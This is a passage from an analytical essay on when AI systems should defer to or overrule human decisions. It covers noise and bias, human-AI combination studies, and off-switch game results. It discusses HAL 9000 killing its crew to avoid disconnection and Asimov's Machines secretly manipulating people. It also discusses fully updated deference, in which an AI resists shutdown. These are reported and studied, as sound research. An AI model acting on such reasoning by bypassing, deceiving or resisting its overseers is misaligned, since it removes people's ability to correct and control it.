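*Bias* is the average deviation of judgements from the right value, and *noise* is their unwanted scatter, which the formula measures as a standard deviation. Suppose an official's forecast of tax revenue is 1 billion too low one year and 5 billion too high the next. Her errors are −1 and +5, so her bias is 2. Each error is 3 away from that average, so her noise is 3. Her mean squared error is the average of 1 and 25, which is 13, or 2² + 3². A machine whose forecast is 3 billion too high every year has a bias of 3 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 9, lower than hers despite its larger bias.

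The formula holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation from the bias. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, and the cross terms average to zero because the deviations do.

The machine's lead depends on how many officials make forecasts and how their errors are scored. If two officials have the same bias and the same amount of noise, but their noise is unrelated, averaging their forecasts halves the squared noise from 9 to 4.5. Together they score 8.5, slightly better than the machine. Squaring also penalises large errors heavily. If the ministry instead averaged the size of the errors, ignoring direction, the single official and the machine would tie at 3 billion. The right measure depends on how much worse a large error is for the country, which can't be determined from the forecasts. However, if the ministry knows the biases and subtracts them, the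 machine becomes perfect while the official still scores 9.

Calculating an error requires a true value to compare against. A forecast of tax revenue can be checked against the actual figure at the end of the year. But if 60% of a town votes for a park and 40% for a car park, there is no true value that the minority got wrong. The same applies to a woman who becomes a nurse while her twin sister becomes a sailor. A machine could use its own estimate of what these people should have chosen as the true value, but the resulting "errors" would only measure how far their choices differ from that estimate.

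Kahneman and his co-authors would reply that noise can be detected without knowing the true value. If two judges would give the same offender two years and eight years, at least one sentence is wrong, whatever the right one is. That reasoning is correct, but it assumes that the judges are supposed to be interchangeable. Voters aren't supposed to be, since the purpose of an election is to find out how they differ.

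### Facts, means and ends

Many decisions can be scored only in part. The minister may have moved the money because she believed that the schools had gained 10,000 pupils, when they had lost 10,000. That is an error of fact, and the machine can show her the register. Or she may be right about the pupils and want them to read better, but spend the money on tablets when teachers would have achieved more. That is an error about means, judged against her own goal. The machine therefore has to know her goal, and it could misjudge the decision if she also wanted the tablets for another reason.

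Now suppose she and the machine agree on how many operations the money would have paid for and how much better the children will read, but she still prefers the reading. They disagree about ends, and no further data about hospitals or schools will make her preference an error.

A rough test for error is whether a person would change her decision if she accepted the machine's facts and forecasts. If she would, the decision was an error by her own standard. If she wouldn't, she and the machine probably disagree about ends, although she might just be too proud to back down. People can abuse this distinction by calling any inconvenient finding a matter of values. A machine with a fixed goal will make the opposite mistake and treat every disagreement about ends as an inefficient way to pursue its own goal.

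Some philosophers hold that goals can be mistaken too. A minister who wanted patients to suffer would be wrong on almost any moral view, even if all her facts were correct. But a machine that overruled her for that reason would be relying on moral knowledge, and a good record in forecasting revenue is very little evidence that it has such knowledge.

### HAL 9000 and Asimov's Machines

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, predicts that a part of the antenna system will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts bring the part inside and find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is mistaken. HAL answers that the discrepancy "can only be attributable to human error", because earlier ones always were. HAL proposes a fair test of its prediction, which is to put the part back and wait for it to fail. Its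 appeal to human error is much less fair, because it names no person and no act. Blaming human error this way ends the inquiry before it has found anything, which is Dekker's complaint about the label.

The astronauts then plan to disconnect HAL if the part doesn't fail. HAL reads their lips, kills all but one of the crew, and tells the survivor, Dave Bowman, that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Disconnecting the mission's computer might be an error about means if Bowman cared only about the mission, but he also wants to stay alive, and HAL ranks the mission above that. HAL presents this conflict of ends as Bowman's bad judgement about a shared end. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL breaks down because the mission's planners ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, which conflicted with its commitment to the truth. So human error was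 involved, but it was a latent condition created by the planners, not the astronauts.

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines manage the world economy in 2052, and small inefficiencies have begun to appear. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, are causing them by disobeying instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that disobedience wouldn't have this effect, because the Machines treat each departure from their advice as data. They predict the size and direction of an executive's next departure and adjust their advice to compensate. Suppose a factory manager always orders a tenth less steel than the Machine recommends. To get him to buy 900 tonnes, it recommends 1,000, and he orders 900 believing that he has defied it.

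In *Noise*'s terms, the Machine cancels his bias before he decides. It couldn't cancel his noise, because if he cut each order by a random amount, the Machine could get the average right but would miss in most months. He would then affect the outcome, but not by choosing anything, so being unpredictable would not restore his agency. His case also combines the two attitudes that premise 3 of the obsolescence argument separates, because the Machine tracks his decision closely even though the decision doesn't change the outcome.

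Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing the inefficiencies deliberately. These are errors if judged by output, but the Machines are following another standard. They have extended their rule against harming a human being to cover harm to humanity, and have decided that humanity needs them in charge, so they do a little damage to their opponents' careers and companies. The Society's members may well be wrong about which system makes people richer, and that would be an error of fact. But anyone who thinks people should govern themselves even if that makes them somewhat poorer has a different goal, and the Machines treat that goal as a risk to manage without ever arguing against it. When Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic and natural forces had always decided. If she is right, people have lost less than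 Byerley thinks, but it doesn't follow that the Society's members were in error. The Machines also keep their corrections secret to avoid resistance, so the factory manager never learns that there is anything to dispute.

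## When adding a human makes a machine's decision worse

Averaging an official's revenue forecast with a machine's can give a worse result than the machine's forecast alone. It can also give a better one, even if the machine is a much better forecaster, as averaging did for two officials because their errors were unrelated.

Suppose a ministry gives the official's forecast a weight of w and the machine's a weight of 1 − w. Neither forecast is biased, so only their scatter matters. Call the spread (standard deviation) of the official's errors σh and that of the machine's errors σm. The correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. The variance of the combined error, which is its spread squared, is

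w²σh² + (1 − w)²σm² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσm

Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives the best weight for the official, as the teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* show:

w = (σm² − ρσhσm) / (σh² + σm² − 2ρσhσm)

Suppose the official's errors have a spread of 2 billion and the machine's a spread of 1 billion. If the errors are unrelated, her forecast should get a weight of 1/5, and including it cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.8, so a much less accurate person can still help. If the correlation is 0.5, the top of the fraction is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is her weight. Her forecast then behaves like the machine's forecast with unrelated scatter added, so all she contributes is noise. Her weight is zero whenever ρ equals σm/σh.

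Above that point, her best weight is negative because her errors tend to exaggerate the machine's. At a correlation of 0.8 it is −1/3, so if the machine forecasts 101 billion and she forecasts 104 billion, the best combination is 100 billion. The ministry is using her forecast as evidence of a shared mistake, much as Asimov's Machine used the factory manager's habits.

Even a person whose errors are unrelated to the machine's makes the decision worse if she has too much influence. In the example, giving the official a weight above 0.4 makes the forecast worse than the machine's alone. A simple average has an error variance of 1.25, and if the official ignores the machine and has the final say, the variance is 4. With the best weight, the combination can never be worse than the better of its two parts, but the ministry has to estimate that weight from past errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022),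 a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that methods ignoring correlations have often done better in practice because people estimate correlations poorly. But if the true correlation is 0.5 and the ministry assumes it is zero, the official gets a weight of 0.2 and the variance rises to 1.12.

An official whose accuracy stays the same adds less to a combined estimate as machines improve. If the spread of the machine's errors falls to 0.1 billion while hers stays at 2 billion, and their errors are unrelated, her best weight is about 0.0025. Including her then cuts the variance by a quarter of one per cent, which is too little to justify a salary. A correlation of just 0.05 between their errors would eliminate even this gain.

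### Meehl's formulas and Kasparov's teams

Paul Meehl's 1954 book made the comparison between experts and formulas a central question in psychology. He reviewed the studies then available and, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), concluded that they strongly favoured statistical prediction over clinicians' judgement.

Later reviews mostly supported Meehl's conclusion. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (1996) covered 136 studies and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior. In a preface from the same year, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician. However, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found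 mechanical methods only about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which drew on 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate.

This research compares ways of *combining* information, but people often collect that information. A psychologist may be good at noticing that a patient is frightened and bad at deciding how much weight to give it. Her observations would then be useful data for the formula, even if her own predictions only added noise.

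Meehl also described an exception, which researchers call the *broken leg* case. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows that he broke his leg this morning, so she should overrule it. But clinicians also make exceptions for facts that don't justify them, and if they do this often enough, their exceptions make the predictions less accurate overall.

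For some years chess seemed to show that people and computers could work well together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue as world champion, Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs who were good at using chess software finished ahead of grandmasters to win an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines. Commentators have used such "centaur" teams to argue that people will remain relevant as AI progresses.

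By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others could see little advantage for human-computer teams over computers playing alone. In a 2017 tournament, a computer came first and the best team came third. Kasparov still said that year that a team with the right operator could beat the top machines. One tournament can't prove him wrong, but the decline is what we would expect from the formula as the machines' errors became smaller and rarer.

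### The 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (*Hedges' g*) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

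Combining people with an AI beat both by 0.46 when the people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. One of the experiments used an AI that was 73% accurate on several tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

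In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. This is plausible, but the pooled results don't test it. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

The effect also depended on the kind of task. Combining people with AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone in decisions between fixed options, but 0.19 above it in creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain could be chance, since only 34 results concern creative tasks, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work benefits because it has routine parts. A person can decide what a picture should show and leave the details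 to the machine, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each made the entire decision, and the person then had to choose between their answers.

These experiments are old by the standards of AI. If the same pattern holds, then on tasks where machines have overtaken people since 2023, human-machine combinations that used to help would now hurt.

### Doctors with AI

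*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports a randomised trial from April 2026 with 101 American physicians. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. They could not use AI for two cases, had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and could use whatever they liked for the other two. The researchers scored the plans against lists of actions that specialists had rated as appropriate or harmful.

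Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and the answers GPT-5.4 gave them. So the physicians had useful knowledge to add, but they lost more by ignoring GPT-5.4's recommendations than they gained by correcting them.

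The scoring may exaggerate their deficit. Wu and colleagues concede that the automatic grader often marked an action as missing if a plan only implied it. A busy doctor may lose points for not writing down that patients should come back if they feel worse, even though she would tell them anyway.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, look at individual decisions. They consider yes-or-no diagnoses where the AI is more accurate than the doctor and the doctor never abandons an answer that the AI agrees with. They prove that the two together are then more accurate than either alone exactly when the doctor's overrides are right more than half the time. They also reanalysed seven studies, five of them with a simulated AI, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below, calculated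 from their counts, shows how often doctors were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their original diagnosis.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
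| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

These results match the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. In the first four studies, the AI was better than the doctors, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the doctors were slightly better than the AI, and the combination beat both. The X-ray study has the largest gain but the least data, with only 288 readings.

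Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Their own counts don't fit this very well, because the main problem seems to have been doctors sticking to their own wrong answers rather than deferring to the AI's. In those four studies, doctors who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer at least 84% of the time. Doctors who had been wrong when the AI was right also kept their answer most of the time, from 59% for heart traces to 84% for knee scans.

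### Finding the cases where people are right

A hospital could avoid both problems by asking the doctor only about cases that the AI is likely to get wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that this approach worked in fact-checking. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the items where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people's was 71.3%. Sending those items to people and leaving the rest to the AI produced better results than using the AI alone. Like the official with a weight of 0.2, the raters were less accurate overall, but their errors differed enough from the AI's to make their judgments useful.

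This has been hard to repeat elsewhere. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions about general knowledge, long documents, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% with human help, a difference of about four questions out of 952. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

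Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly where the model was wrong, so they became more accurate mainly by answering more like the model. For the ministry, this would be like making the official's errors both smaller and more correlated with the machine's.

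A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), reports a higher possible gain. On 12.7% of 3,957 items, groups of people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect method for choosing between them would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. None of the methods tested achieved this gain consistently, and people who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors. The 78.0% is also a generous upper limit because it includes lucky guesses. On a question with four options, someone guessing at random would be right in about a quarter of the cases where the AI is wrong.

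If people are useful because they make different errors, another machine might replace them in that role too. Wu and colleagues found that reviews by models from different companies improved medical plans more than a model's review of its own work did. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, though, pairing people with either Anthropic's Sonnet or Google's Gemini had higher potential performance than pairing the two models with each other. For now, people seem to offer some independence that a second model does not, but the researchers have not found a reliable way to use it.

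### Shared evidence and private knowledge

A person's errors and a machine's are often correlated because both use the same evidence. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a blood marker is nine times as common among people who have it. A doctor who sees the marker should put the probability of disease at 50%. An AI system then warns her about the same patient. If the warning is based on a separate scan that is as informative as the marker, she should now be 90% sure. If it is based on the same marker, she should stay at 50%, but she will reach 90% if she mistakes the warning for new evidence.

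Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake, which economists call *correlation neglect*, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. If the doctor and the AI share little evidence, even a weak AI helps her. With more overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and the hospital should withhold the AI's advice until the AI improves. With a great deal of overlap, assistance is never the best option, and the hospital should switch directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone. In every version of the model, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This harm may already be occurring in radiology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which AI assistance helped some readers of scans and made others worse, in ways that were hard to predict.

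Private knowledge is the best reason to keep a person involved, as with Meehl's broken leg, but these trials provide little evidence that it helps. About four in five of the endoscopists' overrides in the colorectal study were right, but the counts don't show whether the endoscopists knew something the AI didn't or just read the video better. Wu and colleagues' physicians worked from written cases, so they had no chance to notice that a patient was limping or afraid of needles. An experiment that gives the person and the machine the same file can't measure what the person knows from outside it, and probably underestimates the value of a family doctor who has known the patient for ten years.

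But private knowledge doesn't necessarily justify an override. The doctor could tell the system about the limp and let it revise its estimate. If Meehl was right about how people combine evidence, this would often be more accurate than letting her adjust the answer herself. She would still be needed to report what she observed, but only until the system could get that information another way.

### Where there is no answer key

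All these studies score answers against a standard the researchers treat as correct, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a treatment specialists have approved. One of Wu and colleagues' cases is about a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wants to continue taking it. In their example of a stronger answer, the doctor holds the next dose and refers her urgently to an allergist. In the weaker one, the doctor continues treatment with precautions, partly because the patient wants it. Specialists can estimate how likely each plan is to harm her, and a machine may come to do this better than they do. But no score in these trials measures anyone's ability to judge how much danger she should accept for a chance of living longer.

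The finance minister's preference for schools over operations has no spread of errors to put into the formula either. Accuracy alone can't settle whether a better forecaster should also make that choice, because that is a question about authority.

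## Why a machine that learns from people might overrule them

A machine can start overruling people without anyone granting it authority. Suppose a ministry buys a system to carry out whatever the finance minister wants. She can't write down everything she cares about, so the system has to infer some of it from her past decisions. Once it has an estimate of her goals, it can check her next decision against that estimate, and the two may conflict.

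Researchers call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. It searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it.

### Inferring wants from choices

A machine can learn from choices only if it assumes something about how they relate to what the person wants. It could assume that she always picks the best option, but then a single slip would count as proof of a strange desire. Most researchers use the *noisily rational* model instead, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

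P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a. Q(a) is how good that option is by her own standards, including its later consequences. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities we compute exp(βQ(a)) for every option and divide each result by the total. The number β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. (Some of the papers below use the inverse of this β, so that a high value means more error.)

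Suppose the machine knows that the minister prefers either schools or hospitals by one unit, but thinks each preference is equally likely. She chooses schools. If β is 3, she picks the option she prefers 95% of the time, so the machine can be 95% sure that she prefers schools. If β is 0.1, she picks it only 52.5% of the time, so the machine learns almost nothing from her choice. To become 95% sure, it would have to see her choose schools thirty more times than hospitals. If β is 0, no number of choices would be enough.

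This connects the two attitudes in premise 3 of the obsolescence argument. A machine that thinks the minister errs a little has a reason to watch her closely and correct her, but if it thinks she errs so much that her choices carry no information, it has no reason to look at them.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula by showing that, among all the ways a person could choose and still do well enough on average, it adds the fewest further assumptions. But the formula allows only for random mistakes, and people also have biases. Suppose the minister postpones bridge repairs every year because the bill comes before the benefit. A machine using the formula could dismiss one postponement as a random mistake, but it would take twenty as proof that she doesn't care about bridges. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that machines will need richer models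 of human limitations to infer people's values accurately.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because the machine then treats the person's mistakes as what they wanted. Estimating β from the person's behaviour helped, even with many systematic biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to language models, which developers often train by asking people which of two answers is better. Developers normally use one β for all these comparisons, but the paper's method lowers it for those that a known bias has probably distorted, so that they count for less. This should help if the estimates of reliability are right, but whoever makes those estimates also decides whose judgements the model will learn from.

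### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine that is unsure what a person wants would let her switch it off. The robot has an action in mind that is worth some amount U to the human. She knows U and the robot doesn't, but its only goal is to get her as much value as it can. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act without consulting her, which yields U.
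- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the ministry's system is considering closing a small hospital. The closure has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the minister and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for the minister's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average if she never errs, because she will stop the closure whenever it would be bad.

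Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting a perfectly rational human decide whether to switch a robot off is never worse than having the robot act at once or switch itself off. It is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether its action would be good or bad, because the human's decision to switch it off is evidence that the action is bad. Lightning could also turn the robot off, but it is as likely to strike when the plan is good as when it is bad, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

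Now suppose that the minister errs with probability ε, either by blocking a good closure or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε

This is at least 4 only if ε is 1/3 or less, so a minister who is wrong a quarter of the time would keep her veto.

Suppose the system studies the minister for several years and lowers its probability for the bad case to 0.02. Acting at once is now worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4, while waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2ε. The system therefore defers only if ε is below about one in twenty-five, where before the limit was one in three, even though the minister makes no more mistakes than she did then.

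Her veto is worth having when the losses it prevents are at least as large as the gains it blocks by mistake. If the bad case has probability p and costs L, and the good case brings G, this means

pL(1 − ε) ≥ (1 − p)Gε

As a machine nears certainty about what a human wants, even a tiny rate of human error is enough to stop it from deferring to her. Once it is certain, it defers only if she is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a lone toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch.

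A fixed ε is a simplification, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the noisily rational model with β = 0.2, the minister would block the good closure about 12% of the time but allow the bad one only 2% of the time. When the bad case has probability 0.2, waiting is then worth about 7.0 and acting is worth 4, so the system still defers. When the probability is 0.02, waiting is worth about 8.6 and acting is worth 9.4, so the system still acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a human who is rational only with some fixed probability, much like the minister with her ε, and extends the analysis to several agents.

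### When the machine knows something she doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a machine can have a reason to bypass even a person who never makes mistakes.

In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run the old or the new version of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth to her. Not running it is worth 0.

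| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **New system** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best rule is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. She makes no mistake in either case. The assistant bypasses her because old code does little damage when it fails, and she can't take that into account because she doesn't know which code it has.

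If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could leave the decision to her. She would choose correctly every time, and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues also prove that partial disclosure can make a machine defer less, and so can giving the human more information of her own. If the machine observes everything she observes, it never needs to defer to her. A superintelligence with enough sensors might come close to this on questions of fact, but it might not be able to observe what she wants.

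### Learning when to disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that takes a series of orders from a person who knows what she wants. After each order, the robot estimates her goals from all her orders so far, then obeys or does something else. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it serves her better on average by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best by her own standards. The less rational she is, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of her goals.

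All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot had the wrong list of things the person might care about. When the list included irrelevant extra items, the robot was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeys. When items were missing, it disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than the robot that always obeys.

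Suppose the minister wants poor regions to get a fair share of the budget, but the machine's model of her goals includes only total health and exam results. Whenever she favours a poor region, her order looks like a mistake because the model can't represent her reason for it. More evidence won't correct this, since fairness isn't among the goals the machine considers. If no goal in its model would make her order the best one, the machine will refuse even her first order.

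Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. The robot starts by obeying, say, ten orders. For each one, it infers the person's goals from that order alone, as if it were the first, and checks whether those goals would lead it to obey. If the robot has an adequate model and uses a simple method of estimation, they nearly always should. If they do so much less often, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should go on obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

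### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the robot in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from her use of the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources, and then decide.

In the hospital example, suppose the system can predict from the minister's record whether she would welcome the closure, and is wrong with probability δ. Acting on this prediction without asking her is worth 8 − 12δ, compared with 8 − 12ε for asking her. So the system has a reason to bypass her once it predicts her wishes more reliably than she acts on them.

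A machine that is uncertain about its goal defers to people because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it no longer has that reason to defer. It may still be uncertain, but if nothing people do could reduce the uncertainty, it will act on the average of the remaining possibilities. A machine that can foresee this also has a reason to resist being switched off today, because it expects to pursue its goal better after it has learned more. This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley research group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

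Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose programmers believe they have made it serve human preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. If people protested, it might learn something about the colour, but it would keep making paperclips.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach answer that if a machine really has learned what people want, overruling them gives them what they want. They think the objection shows only that designers must give the machine starting assumptions that let it learn the right goals from the evidence. That is true, but people need an off switch mainly in case the designers got those assumptions wrong. A machine that has learned the wrong goals from all the available evidence will be as confident as one that has learned the right ones.

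### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't lead a machine to the right goals. They describe a person by two things the machine can't see. A *reward function* R states how much she wants each outcome, and a *planner* p, which contains all her skill and all her biases, turns those wants into behaviour. The machine sees only the resulting behaviour π, where

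p(R) = π

Even if the machine knew what a person would do in every possible situation, it could not work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. For any set of wants, however bizarre, there is some planner (a way of turning wants into actions) that would produce exactly her behaviour.

Suppose the minister moves money to schools and children read better as a result. On one reading, she wants children to read well and knows how to help them. On the opposite reading, she wants them to read badly but is so consistently wrong about education that she always does what helps them most. Armstrong and Mindermann write these readings as (p, R) and (−p, −R). Both predict the same decisions in every case, so no further observation can show which is right. But a machine that tried to help her on the second reading would try to make children read worse, for example by closing libraries.

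The opposite reading seems absurdly complicated, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure the two readings are about equally simple, because reversing both signs takes very little extra code. It is simpler still to say that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that whatever she does is exactly what she wants, so she never errs. A realistic account, in which she wants some things and falls short of them in particular ways, has to specify each of her biases and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they can't prove it, that this makes the realistic account longer than the absurd ones.

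Some opposite readings of the same behavior are quite plausible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a hand that only one rare combination can beat, and she calls when Bob bets as if he has it. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds that he doesn't have it, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he does. We could try to find out by watching how she plays when she knows his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but reply that people already make many assumptions about one another when they interpret such evidence.

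A system's estimate of how often the minister makes mistakes therefore depends partly on assumptions it can't infer from her behaviour. If it assumes she never makes mistakes, ε is zero and it will always defer to her. If it assumes she is consistently wrong, it will oppose everything she does.

Recent work looks for ways around the problem. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a simpler result about records of a person's life. If two possible people would leave identical records but want different things, any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time about one of them, however long the records are. Asking the person can settle the matter if her answers are reliable, and so can an experiment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends experiments, in which researchers change people's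 circumstances and see how their behaviour changes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the person's goal is known, so that the machine can learn how actions relate to goals and apply this to other tasks.

The person may also still be learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if the machine knows only that her regret shrinks over time, it can work out her favourite option in each situation but can't draw general conclusions about how she ranks the rest. It can recover the ranking if it also assumes that she is noisily rational, but the paper concedes that this assumption doesn't account for human limitations.

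Each of these methods adds an assumption, such as that her answers are sincere or that she makes the same sort of mistakes in the ministry as in the test. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They don't think learning what people want is hopeless, since people judge one another's motives every day and often agree. But someone has to choose the assumptions, and when the minister and the machine disagree about whether she made an error or has a different goal, they may be disagreeing about one of these assumptions.

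### Keeping the machine uncertain

The simplest way to keep the machine deferential is to prevent it from becoming too confident. The ministry could fix the machine's probability for the bad case at 0.2, whatever the machine learned, and the minister would keep her veto as long as her error rate stayed below a third.

Making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for something as complicated as a national budget. A machine that ignores what it has learned about hospitals will also give the minister worse advice about them.

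*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person who tells it, among other things, whether she wants it switched off. As the title indicates, the approach requires more than uncertainty. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another. A machine could then put obeying a shutdown order above any gain from its task, regardless of how unsure it is.

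### Building in corrigibility

A machine is *corrigible* if it accepts correction even when it is confident the correction is a mistake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible machine tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

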